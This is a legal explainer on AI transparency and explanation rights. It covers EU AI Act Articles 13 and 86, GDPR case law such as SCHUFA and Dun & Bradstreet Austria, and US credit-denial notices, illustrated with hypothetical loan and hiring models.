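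Cutter's *Explain Yourself* traces this arrangement to product-safety law, which puts most duties on the manufacturer. A crane manufacturer, for example, writes a manual for the crane's operators, not for people who walk underneath. A loan applicant who wants an explanation has to ask the lender for it, under Article 86 of the Act or data protection law.

People often think the Act requires more than it does. *Transparent AI* (2025), for example, describes it as obliging providers to make their systems interpretable to affected people as well as users. The confusion may come from the 2021 proposal, which called the deployer the "user", a word that could easily suggest anyone affected by the system.

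A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Its developers then have to write instructions for its own loan officers.

### The three paragraphs

The first paragraph of Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Interpreting an output means knowing what it stands for, which the bank employee who saw the score 0.794 did not. Using it appropriately also means knowing when not to rely on it.

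The paragraph adds that the "type and degree" of transparency must be appropriate, and ties this to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) found that transparency had two purposes in the proposed version, to empower the user and to achieve compliance with the law. Because the applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, a system could be transparent enough for Section 3 and still leave the lender struggling to explain a decision to an applicant. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) suggests that the deployer's duty to explain may indirectly create work for developers. A careful lender would include that work in the purchase contract.

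The second paragraph of Article 13 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. The Act's recitals explain its aims but do not create duties of their own. Under Recital 72, providers should consider the needs and "foreseeable knowledge" of the deployers they are selling to (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*). For example, a small lender may need a sentence explaining a calibration curve that a bank's statisticians would already understand. The recital also recommends including examples of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid.

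The third paragraph lists what the instructions must contain. The last column shows what a seller might write about the loan model.

| Required content | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | None | Name and address of the software company |
| Intended purpose | None | Consumer loans, not rental applications |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None | Tested on borrowers from 2025; may do worse in a recession |
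| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None | May overestimate risk for recent immigrants with short credit records |
| Ability to provide information that helps explain the output | "Where applicable" | Displays a SHAP score for each input |
| Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" | Error rate for self-employed applicants |
| Specifications for input data, or relevant facts about training and test data | "When appropriate" | Enter income before tax |
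| Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" | 0.90 is the estimated chance of default within a year |
| Changes the provider has planned in advance | If any | Retraining every January |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | An officer reviews every refusal |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | Replace after five years |
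| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" | Where to find the record of each score |

### What the conditions leave open

The phrase "where applicable" in the item on explanations matters most to this subject. The item requires providers to disclose any feature that helps explain a system's outputs but does not clearly require them to build one, so a provider whose system lacks such a feature can argue that it has nothing to describe. The entry on human oversight similarly covers whatever technical aids are "put in place".

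The same condition gives a provider much weaker grounds for omitting information needed to interpret the output. Article 13's first paragraph applies to every high-risk system, and credit scores probably always need some interpretation.

The condition on group performance could let a seller leave out a serious weakness. Suppose a loan model is right about 90% of 1,000 applicants, but only about 60 of the 100 who are self-employed. It is then right about 93% of everyone else. A lender that sees only the overall figure would have no reason to be more cautious with scores for self-employed people. The seller might say that a breakdown was not appropriate because it designed the product for applicants in general. That argument would be weaker if the gap affected an ethnic group, because the seller must always disclose known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. A seller that never measured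 the gap could still say it had not known, and the dispute would then be about whether the risk was foreseeable.

Providers of lending and hiring systems are the first to judge whether they meet these requirements, because the Act lets them assess their own compliance before selling. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirements into questions that a provider should be able to answer. For example, a provider that leaves out explanation features should be able to explain why it thinks they are not applicable and how their absence will affect human oversight. The provider's technical file must also include an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output, so an authority can later check whether the provider considered them.

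### Logs, oversight and the deployer's duties

The meaning of "appropriate" in Article 13's first paragraph depends in large part on the deployer's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, sets out these duties in Article 26. The lender must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent and trained people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

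The requirement is partly circular because the provider must make the system transparent enough for the lender to do its duty, and part of that duty is to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could write "refuse everyone above 0.50" and claim that any lender can comply without understanding the model.

Article 14, on human oversight, closes most of this loophole. It requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their relevant capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A loan officer who knows only the threshold cannot sensibly decide when to override it. The article is also meant to keep overseers aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, but the experiments on advice and explanations give little reason to think that awareness will be enough.

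Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support both monitoring after the system's sale and the deployer's own monitoring under Article 26. Where relevant, Article 13 requires instructions for collecting and reading these logs. Deployers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires.

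For credit and hiring, the Act does not list the exact fields to record. Punzi and colleagues ask whether a provider logs only *metadata*, such as the time and the model version, or the full inputs and outputs as well. With the applicant's inputs and the right model version, an expert could check a decision by changing one fact and running the model again, as the employer did to test whether SQL was the real reason for Leila's rejection. Metadata alone would not show why the model rejected her.

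### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the Act sets separate transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that these duties began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for marking output from systems already on the market.

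If an employer's chatbot interviews Leila, Article 50 entitles her to know that it is a chatbot, but not how the software ranked her answers. So when a company says its hiring assistant meets the EU's transparency rules, it may mean only that applicants are told they are talking to a machine.

### Must the model be readable?

Scholars disagree about how much Article 13 requires of the model itself. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate between those who think transparent models will have to replace black boxes and those who think explanation tools may be enough. Others think good documentation can satisfy the article without either.

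*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) leans towards the strictest reading. It interprets the Act as promoting transparency by design "rather than relying on post-hoc explainability". The best support for this is Recital 72, under which deployers should be able to understand "how the AI system works", and Article 13's opening requirement, which concerns how providers design and develop the system.

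Article 13 requires only enough transparency to interpret and use a system's output, and a recital cannot turn that into a stronger duty. If every model had to be readable, it would also be odd to require information about explanation features only "where applicable". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, which depends on neural networks that nobody can read. A rule that every model be readable would effectively ban these systems, which other articles regulate in detail.

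The drafting history weakly supports the same reading. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reports that the text national governments' representatives presented in November 2022 omitted several revisions meant to ensure interpretability. Negotiations continued after that, so the omission doesn't settle what the final wording means. Nothing in the final wording resembles Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well.

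On the second reading, a provider can keep a black-box system but must supply tools that explain individual outputs. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argued from the draft that Articles 13 and 14 seem to require explanations after the fact, relying particularly on Article 14's reference to "interpretation tools and methods". The final text keeps this reference, but it is a weak basis for a duty to provide such tools because it mentions them only as an example of what an overseer should take into account, if they are available.

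Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) also worked from the draft in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, and came close to the third reading. They thought it arguably imposed no duty to explain high-risk systems, only a duty to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the proposal neither required explanation tools nor banned black boxes, and relied on documentation and human oversight instead. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches most of the required contents with ordinary engineering records, such as model cards (short standard descriptions of a model), and lists explanation techniques as one way to meet some of the requirements.

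The documentation reading fits the wording best, provided that documentation is judged by whether it works. The first paragraph requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider may achieve this with a readable model, an explanation tool, a well-written manual or a combination. But if loan officers still misread the scores after studying the manual, the provider has not met the standard, however complete the manual is. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the duty does not yet apply.

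### A loan model with a SHAP display

Suppose the imaginary lender buys its loan model from a company as a black box, with a screen that shows SHAP scores. For the refused applicant, the screen shows "risk 0.90; low income +0.45; high debt +0.35".

On the strict reading, the scores would not help the company comply if the model behind them were a large neural network. If the model were the four-row table, the company could comply by showing the table. On the second reading, the display seems to be what the law requires, because it is an interpretation tool that explains each output.

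The screen could still lead the officer to use the output badly. An officer who subtracts the debt score from the risk will wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would not be enough. The screen also does not state the baseline. The company's calculations are correct, but the output is not usable for one of the most obvious questions a loan officer might ask.

Better instructions would fix much of this by stating the baseline, warning officers not to use the scores to predict the effect of a change, and telling them to enter the new debt and run the model again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that document explanation methods in this way. It argues that they could help providers meet the requirements on explaining and interpreting outputs, and help deployers understand what the system can do.

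The company might then find that it doesn't need SHAP. A calibrated risk estimate, a clear account of what the number means, error rates for different groups and a button for trying other inputs would probably help the officer more. The company can find out by giving loan officers some cases and seeing whether they draw the right conclusions. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they verify that deployers interpret the output correctly, and whether the information they provide accurately reflects the process that produced the output, neither of which a satisfaction survey would answer.

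The instructions should also specify who sets the threshold, so that a lender that sets its own threshold knows the refusal is its decision.

### A language model that ranks applicants

Punzi and colleagues studied a harder case with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their hypothetical recruitment system uses another company's language model to extract facts from CVs, score applicants against a job description, and produce a shortlist. The company that builds the recruitment system is the provider, so it must comply with Article 13 even if it cannot see inside the language model.

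The law gives the recruitment company only limited help. The maker of a general-purpose language model must give companies that build on it a high-level description of the model, how it was developed and where its data came from. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the more detailed file, which includes the reasons for key design choices. Trade secrets can restrict disclosure further. Under the Act, the two companies must settle in a written agreement what information and technical access the recruitment company needs, but a small firm has little bargaining power against the maker of a leading model. Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary contract terms that the Act encourages it to recommend.

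The strict reading would rule out such a system, since nobody can follow how a large language model reaches a score. The second reading would have the recruitment company attach an explanation, most easily a paragraph of model-generated reasons. That could make matters worse, because Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct. If the gap in Leila's employment lowered her score but the paragraph says she lacks SQL, instructions that describe the paragraph as "the reasons for the ranking" are incorrect. The company could accurately describe it as a summary of the applicant's strengths and weaknesses that may not match what determined the score. A recruiter could use it to find things to check in the CV, but not to learn why Leila came fortieth.

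The company can still learn something about the model by testing it from outside. Punzi and colleagues suggest *ablation* tests, in which developers remove an item from CVs and measure how the scores change. If the language model is open, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the company could also apply attribution methods to the numbers inside the network. The results might show, for instance, that employment gaps lower scores more than missing skills do. The company would then have to fix the problem or tell employers about it.

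Some of the most useful instructions would describe the system's limits without explaining the model. Suppose Leila scores 71 and another applicant 73, but the score for the same CV varies by five points from run to run. A recruiter who sees only first and second place will treat the difference as real. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they tell deployers when scores are too close to separate two applicants. The instructions should also name the languages and CV formats the provider has tested, and warn employers against using a system tested on engineers to rank executives.

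Even accurate instructions can go out of date. If the language model's maker releases a new version that changes the rankings, the accuracy figures in the instructions may no longer hold. The recruitment company therefore needs to log which version scored each applicant, test each new version before using it, and revise its instructions. A contract that lets the model's maker change versions without notice would make it very hard to comply.

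### The new timetable

The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as lending and hiring. Less than a week before, an amending law took effect that postponed them. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Parliament had approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. It left the wording of Article 13 alone and changed the starting dates:

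| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or their safety components | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit before the starting date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a credit model in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2035 without having to comply with Article 13, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

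This gives sellers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigns afterwards. It may also cause disputes over whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design, which the amending law does not specify.

### Standards, guidelines and fines

The EU planned to fill in the details of Article 13 through *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists such a standard, systems that conform to it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others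 were still in development, so providers do not yet have a harmonised standard that specifies how transparent a credit model has to be.

The Commission is also supposed to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13. The amending law extends the guidelines to the deployer's duties but sets no date for issuing them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover only Article 50.

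Legislators said they postponed the duties partly because the standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to appoint national authorities. This shows how much they expected providers to depend on the standards and guidance. They want the missing documents ready well before December 2027, but earlier deadlines were missed, so these documents may be late again.

Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The 2026 amendment extends this rule to somewhat larger companies. It also adds fines for breaking the duties on cooperation between suppliers, which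 may give recruitment companies some leverage when they ask a language model's maker for information. Each country sets its own rules on penalties within these limits and can use warnings as well as fines.

### Too vague or too burdensome

The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022) criticized the draft Act for not defining either term. It pointed out that different explanation methods can give different answers, and that the provider, whose interests may differ from the user's, chooses the method. The final Act still defines neither term and still leaves the choice to the provider. Article 13 does not specify, for example, which baseline a SHAP display must use.

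Other critics object to how little the public learns. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, challenged what they called the "logics of secrecy" within the proposed Act. Article 13 is open to this criticism because a lender could receive excellent instructions and keep them private. The instructions may help the lender's officers make better decisions, but an outside researcher, or an applicant who suspects discrimination, cannot read them.

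Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and bought time. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues gives an idea of the work involved. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the rules on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions for one recruitment system. The law does not require a provider to answer all of these questions, which the researchers wrote themselves. They have not yet tested the toolkit in user studies, so nobody knows how long it takes to complete or whether it improves the instructions for use.

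The two complaints are compatible. A company that doesn't know how much transparency is enough may pay lawyers to write far more than its customers can use, while a less careful competitor may write only two pages. The Center for Data Innovation asked for clearer definitions but did not want the law to prescribe an explanation method. That seems sensible, because SHAP and a rerun of the model produced such different answers to the question about debt. A standard could instead require providers to test whether typical deployers interpret the output correctly, and to report the results.

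The burden also depends on the model. A seller of the four-row loan table could print the whole rule on the first page of its instructions, and a loan officer could check any score against it. The seller would still have to report accuracy, risks and maintenance, but it would not need to explain baselines, warn about misleading attributions or request documentation from another company. Readable models are therefore less work to sell under Article 13, although it does not require providers to choose them.

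## What the affected person can demand

A refused applicant can make demands under two European provisions, though not under Article 13 of the AI Act. The first is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement. The second, Article 86 of the AI Act, covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. In the United States, a law from the 1970s requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

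### The argument over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions and about their likely consequences.

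Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71 does, and recitals are not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give the same "meaningful information" when they obtain someone's data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, so the three thought it too covered only how a system works in general. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the lender's model uses income and debt, but not what led to the refusal.

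Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least help that person use their other rights. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are so different, since someone who knows how a model works and what went into it can often figure out the decision. That is true of the lender's four-row table, but much less true of a large neural network, where a general description may reveal almost nothing about one refusal.

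### When a credit score is a decision

The first major case came from Germany. After a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores, to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts it had used or how much weight it gave each one, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

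If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given OQ an explanation. SCHUFA had calculated the score but claimed to have decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, closed this gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22. The CJEU also read the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

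After the ruling, the German court still had to decide OQ's own case. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's conditions.

The CJEU set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A loan officer told to refuse everyone above 0.50 clearly draws strongly on the score, but an officer who overrules a third of the scores is harder to classify. European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender could therefore avoid Article 22 by giving its officers real discretion. That might help applicants, although people in the experiments on AI advice often followed the advice when it was wrong.

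### Ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit was very good, so the explanation evidently did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

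In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company owed CK a better explanation or a proper reason for withholding one. When she tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the company had done enough, though it had sent her nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what a proper answer would contain. The expert said it should include her data, the formula, the value the formula gave each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. It should also list scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With those scores, CK could have checked the explanation much as Glenn Rodríguez checked his COMPAS score against other prisoners' forms.

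The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the 2017 dispute. The court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the automated process works and the result it produced for the person affected. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. Sending only a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A list of a neural network's parameters would therefore not count as an explanation, but the four-row table probably would.

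For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier. The lender might therefore meet its duty by writing, "With normal debt, you would have got the loan." But the court did not say how many such changes a company must disclose, so the applicant might never learn that a normal income would also have been enough.

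### Trade secrets

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a general rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, though secrecy cannot justify refusing all information.

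This procedure resembles the confidential disclosure that Wexler describes in American civil cases. It also eases the conflict between explanations people can understand and explanations experts can check, because the applicant can get two plain sentences while an official compares them with the formula. In Houston, by contrast, the judge left the vendor's secrets protected and suggested that the school district stop using the scores.

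An official will make that comparison only if someone brings a case and the authority has staff who can test a credit model. The German authority had rejected OQ's complaint because nobody had shown that SCHUFA was breaking the national rules on scoring. OQ could hardly have shown that without the information she was asking for.

A counterfactual reveals much less about a model than the model's formula does, so a lender that could have given one will find it harder to argue that trade secrets prevent it from explaining a refusal.

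### When a person makes the decision

According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, the article applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if the decision is not automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, except for critical infrastructure.

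The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If an employer explained the system's role properly, Leila could learn whether the software had only extracted facts from her CV or had ranked her fortieth, and whether a recruiter had read applications that far down the list. The term "main elements" is less clear, and could mean the facts that counted most or little more than the outcome and a general reason for it. The article does not mention the logic of the system, the weight of each fact or what would have changed the result.

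BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's largest consumer organisation, argues for a generous reading of Article 86, under which people would learn what the system is for, which of their data it used and how it arrived at the outcome. BEUC argues that the court's interpretation of "meaningful" in CK's case should carry over, because explanations under both laws are supposed to help people use other rights, such as the right to complain to a supervisory authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. An applicant cannot complain that nobody properly oversaw the system without knowing who reviewed the score. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this reading, but the 2026 amendment did not add Article 86 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

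EU or national law can restrict the Article 86 right, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that the article does not apply where the GDPR already gives the person an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has argued that the article may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed the article's role further, because more scores now count as automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 86 remains useful when a person really weighs the output, as a recruiter might when reading Leila's CV alongside a ranking.

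The penalties also differ. A company that denies people their rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Act's main list of duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million does not include Article 86, so the penalty for violating that article depends mostly on national law.

### What the 2026 reforms changed

The law that postponed Article 13 did not amend Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Before the reform, a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date for Article 86.

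An applicant who relied on that date today might not get an explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed to December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any. The applicant could reply that the article refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring. The lender's argument seems stronger, because a system on that list becomes high-risk only through the postponed rules.

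The exemption for older systems could matter even more. It covers "operators", which includes both providers and deployers. On a literal reading, a private lender that bought its model in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation of its decisions.

In a separate bill, the Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which would have let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. That draft was only a negotiating text, but the AI law adopted in July 2026 did not amend the GDPR either.

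### American credit notices

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to do this. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a points system or a neural network made the decision, so American applicants do not have to show that a machine decided alone.

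The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with credit. But the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against them. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

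Lenders can choose how to select the reasons they give. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. As with SHAP scores, the choice of baseline can change the result, so one lender might name both income and debt while another names only debt.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. In May 2025 the CFPB (2025) withdrew the circular along with many other guidance documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists another withdrawn document, about the agency's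 sample forms. Lenders had sometimes ticked the nearest reason on a form even when it did not match the real one.

The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the withdrawals removed only the agency's interpretation of it. A rule that took effect in July 2026 amended Regulation B, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns notices. One of them still makes the notices less useful, because the regulation no longer recognises claims of disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group. An applicant may still learn that the lender counted the age of their car, but can no longer use Regulation B to argue that this unintentionally disadvantages a particular group.

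### Three letters to the same applicant

The imaginary lender might write:

| Law | Possible letter | What the applicant still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the score settled the matter | "Our software used your income and debt. With normal debt, you would have got the loan." | That a normal income would also have been enough |
| Article 86, if an officer weighed the score and the article applies | "Our software rated you as high-risk. An officer reviewed your application and agreed. The main elements were your income and debt." | Whether changing only one of them would be enough |
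| US credit law | "Income; level of debt" | Whether changing only one would be enough, and whether software was involved |

These letters come from a cautious lender that discloses about as little as it can. A more open lender could send the whole table under any of these laws. None of the laws clearly requires the lender to justify its threshold of 0.50, or to promise that it will still use the same model when the applicant returns.

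If the real reason had been that the applicant applied after midnight, the American notice would have to name the time of the application, and an explanation under the GDPR should too. Neither law would clearly entitle the applicant to learn why the lender cares about the time. Leila would get no notice under the American law, because it covers only credit.

### Whether the explanation must be true

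The GDPR comes closest to an express requirement of faithfulness. The CJEU required an account of the principles "actually applied". It held that if the real assessment differed from the one sent to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result. The rules "refuse if income is low" and "refuse anyone from that district" would both fail this test, and the second would fail even if it matched every decision. An employer that sent Leila a language model's paragraph about SQL would probably fail it too if her employment gap was the real reason.

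American law requires a lender to report accurately which factors counted, but not how they affected the decision. A lender can accurately list "income; level of debt" as its reasons without saying that the combination produced most of the risk. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not mention accuracy. It requires explanations to be "meaningful", which a false one could hardly be, but a court would have to draw that conclusion.

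None of these laws clearly gives the applicant the means to check an explanation. The Vienna court asked whether CK had to receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not order the company to send her the expert's list of scores. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets people check their own data, and it left disputes over protected information to authorities and courts. An applicant will therefore seldom discover that a lender gave a false reason, though they can easily discover that it recorded someone else's debt.

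### Rights that people have to use

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?* that individual rights to transparency could give people a false sense of protection. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use these rights well, and the people a bad model harms most may have the least of all three. Someone who has been refused a loan has to know that the right exists, write to the correct company, recognise an inadequate answer and then complain about it.

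Few people would persist as long as OQ and CK did in the two European cases. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited until December 2023 for a ruling that sent her case back to the German court. CK won in October 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to send her, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month.

One person's court case can help others. Credit agencies across the EU must now follow the rulings that OQ and CK obtained, even when dealing with people who have never heard of either case. Legislators have also added the AI Act to the laws that consumer groups can enforce through collective actions, so one organisation can act for thousands of applicants.

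The American system puts less of the burden on the applicant because many lenders send their reasons with the refusal. BEUC wants European deployers to do the same under Article 86, and to explain why within a short deadline if they think they owe no explanation. This would help people who do not know what to ask for, but it would not help them judge whether the answer is true. Because each applicant sees only their own letter, they also could not tell from it whether the lender refuses immigrants more often than other people with similar finances.

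Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's impact in advance and having independent bodies certify it. An inspector with access to the model can test thousands of cases without waiting for a refused applicant to complain. But the inspector would not know that a debt recorded against an applicant belongs to somebody else, so the applicant still needs a letter saying that debt counted against them.
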